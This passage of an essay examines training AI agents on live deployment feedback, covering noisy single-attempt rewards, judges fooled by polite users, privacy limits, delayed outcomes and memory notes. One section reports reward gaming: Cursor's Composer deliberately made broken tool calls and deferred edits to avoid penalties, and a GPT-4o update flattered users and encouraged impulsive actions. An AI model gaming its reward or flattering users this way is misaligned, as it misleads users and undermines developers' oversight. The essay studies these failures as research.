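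### One attempt and an uncertain grade

A customer normally wants one attempt at a task, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare it with. The developer could subtract the average reward across all customers instead, but that average fits individual tasks poorly. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, the overall average is 50%, so a success on an easy task counts as +0.5 when it should count as +0.1. The variance of the reward signal is then almost three times as high as it would be if the developer subtracted each task's own average. A value model that predicts each task's difficulty would remove much of this noise, as in Hou and colleagues' method. Running extra attempts on a copy of the project would also work, but the developer would have to pay for them.

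The grade itself may be wrong. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated agents that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The agents were small, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the 127 runs each covered between two weeks and a year of simulated time. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction. One version of this judge counted polite thanks for a failed shopping task as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training.

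A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcome. By day 60, they had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work, because clear verdicts were scarce.

In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. A better judge would not fix this, because the customers didn't know the result. Customers of long projects will often be in the same position. Someone who receives a large program can see that it runs, but not whether it will be easy to change next year.

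Privacy further limits what developers can use. European Union data protection law requires a legal basis for training on personal data. Businesses are likely to commission many of the longest projects, but OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2025 that they did not train on business customers' data by default. Dong and colleagues say that developers must rigorously remove personal details from live session data. This is harder for a month of emails, files and decisions than for a few lines of code. Kongsilp proposes training small models on the user's own device, which would protect privacy but give each model only one user's experience.

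### Gaming the user's approval

Live training gives a model new ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid the penalty by deliberately making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. They argue that live users make gaming easier to detect, because people who need working code will complain. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly.

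User feedback can reward a fault that users like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, fully released on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small live test liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

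This was an ordinary update, not continuous live training, and the ratings were only one of several changes. But OpenAI had used approval from users both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the live test was badly suited to catching a model that had become too eager to please. A developer who trains and tests new versions on the same user reactions has the same problem.

Frequent releases also leave less time to find such problems. OpenAI recognised this one about two days after the full release, and in that time a five-hour cycle could have produced nine more versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that continual learning removes the boundary between training and deployment, so a safety test of one fixed version no longer covers the version people are using.

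OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This correction is sensible, but it means waiting longer for the reward.

### Results that arrive a month later

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents on longer tasks to get feedback from users once every few hours or less often. That feedback should be clearer, since users will be judging finished work, but Cursor was still adapting its method to it. By January 2026, Cursor was experimenting with coding agents that ran for weeks.

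With a five-hour cycle, a model would receive 144 updates during a 30-day task. The result would then reflect decisions by a version 144 updates old. That lag exceeds 128 updates, the most that training tolerated in the experiments described earlier. Updating less often would reduce the lag, but 1,000 updates would then take years, just as in simulation. More customers would make each batch larger but wouldn't make the results arrive sooner. Real projects may also be slower than simulated ones, because the agent has to wait for people to answer and for goods to arrive.

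Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes time, and suggest that this could be a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. One of their main examples of learning from experience, DeepMind's AlphaProof, generated 100 million proofs by working with a formal proof system. A program can check such proofs without waiting for the outside world, so AlphaProof's success is little evidence that the approach would work for projects that take a month to show a result.

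A developer could train on earlier signals, but improving these can make the long-term results worse. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces a simulation in which an agent buys fresh produce for a wholesaler for 90 days. If the agent fails to deliver a restaurant's full order, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks. In an early experiment, training on a daily measure of restocking raised that measure but lowered the 90-day results.

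Records of earlier work can still make training cheaper. Bansal and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters by starting it on days partway through stronger models' runs, so it didn't have to start every quarter from the beginning. On a business it had not seen before, the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could easily be chance. The method relied on a simulator that could restore any past morning exactly, which nobody can do with a real business.

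### Notes instead of new weights

An agent can also learn on the job without changing its weights, by keeping notes that it reads before the next task. Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning includes this kind of adaptation. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could work much like on-the-job learning without a breakthrough in training. The agent can write a note from a single example and use it at once, and the customer can keep the note private or delete it. Lambert made a similar case in Interconnects for ChatGPT's memory of past chats, partly because he worried about companies optimising models on intimate conversations.

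Changing the weights for one user is much harder. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it has already learned. Cursor avoids this by combining data from many users, but then the model can't learn anything specific to one user's work. Sutton believes that giving each weight its own learning rate and regularly adding new random units would solve the problem. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model this way from the start.

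Patel doubts that notes are enough. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Mowshowitz, who quotes the comparison in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that a model can read far more notes than a student can and can write programs to do what it can't do directly. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that reinforcement learning could resemble human learning on the job, but that current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt.

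The wholesale simulation gives Patel some support. Notes can store a lesson, but an agent may need training to act on it consistently. Every agent kept a notebook. In 69 of 323 quarters, an agent wrote that customers were ordering less because of its own missed deliveries, but it protected all its customers within three days of the note in only 12 of those quarters. Agents also stocked less than 60% of their own written demand forecast in 107 of 136 cases. After training, the 27-billion-parameter model reversed its decisions to protect customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, although it was hardly any better at recognising that empty shelves hide lost sales.

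### A test on customers' projects

None of these studies trained an agent on the results of real projects that took many hours. Cursor's feedback mostly arrives within an hour, Tencent's examples are single code completions, and Kongsilp's year-long runs consist of short tasks. Dong and colleagues describe learning from work that lasts days or weeks as an unsolved problem, because it is hard to tell which of the agent's suggestions led to the final result.

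An AI company could run the missing experiment on software projects that take an agent about a day, with its customers' permission. It would start with a model trained only on short episodes, because if the model had already practised long projects in simulation, the experiment could not show that such practice is unnecessary. One copy would train on customers' completed projects, with rewards based on how well the software worked a month later. Another would train on simulated day-long projects at the same total cost to the company, and a third would keep its weights fixed and take notes. The company would then assign new customers to the three copies at random and count the defects that appeared in each copy's work over the following three months.

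Deployment could replace simulated episodes of this length if the copy trained on customers' projects did at least as well as the copy trained in simulation, and reached that level no later. The company would then need to repeat the comparison with week-long projects, where results arrive later and the model changes more in the meantime.
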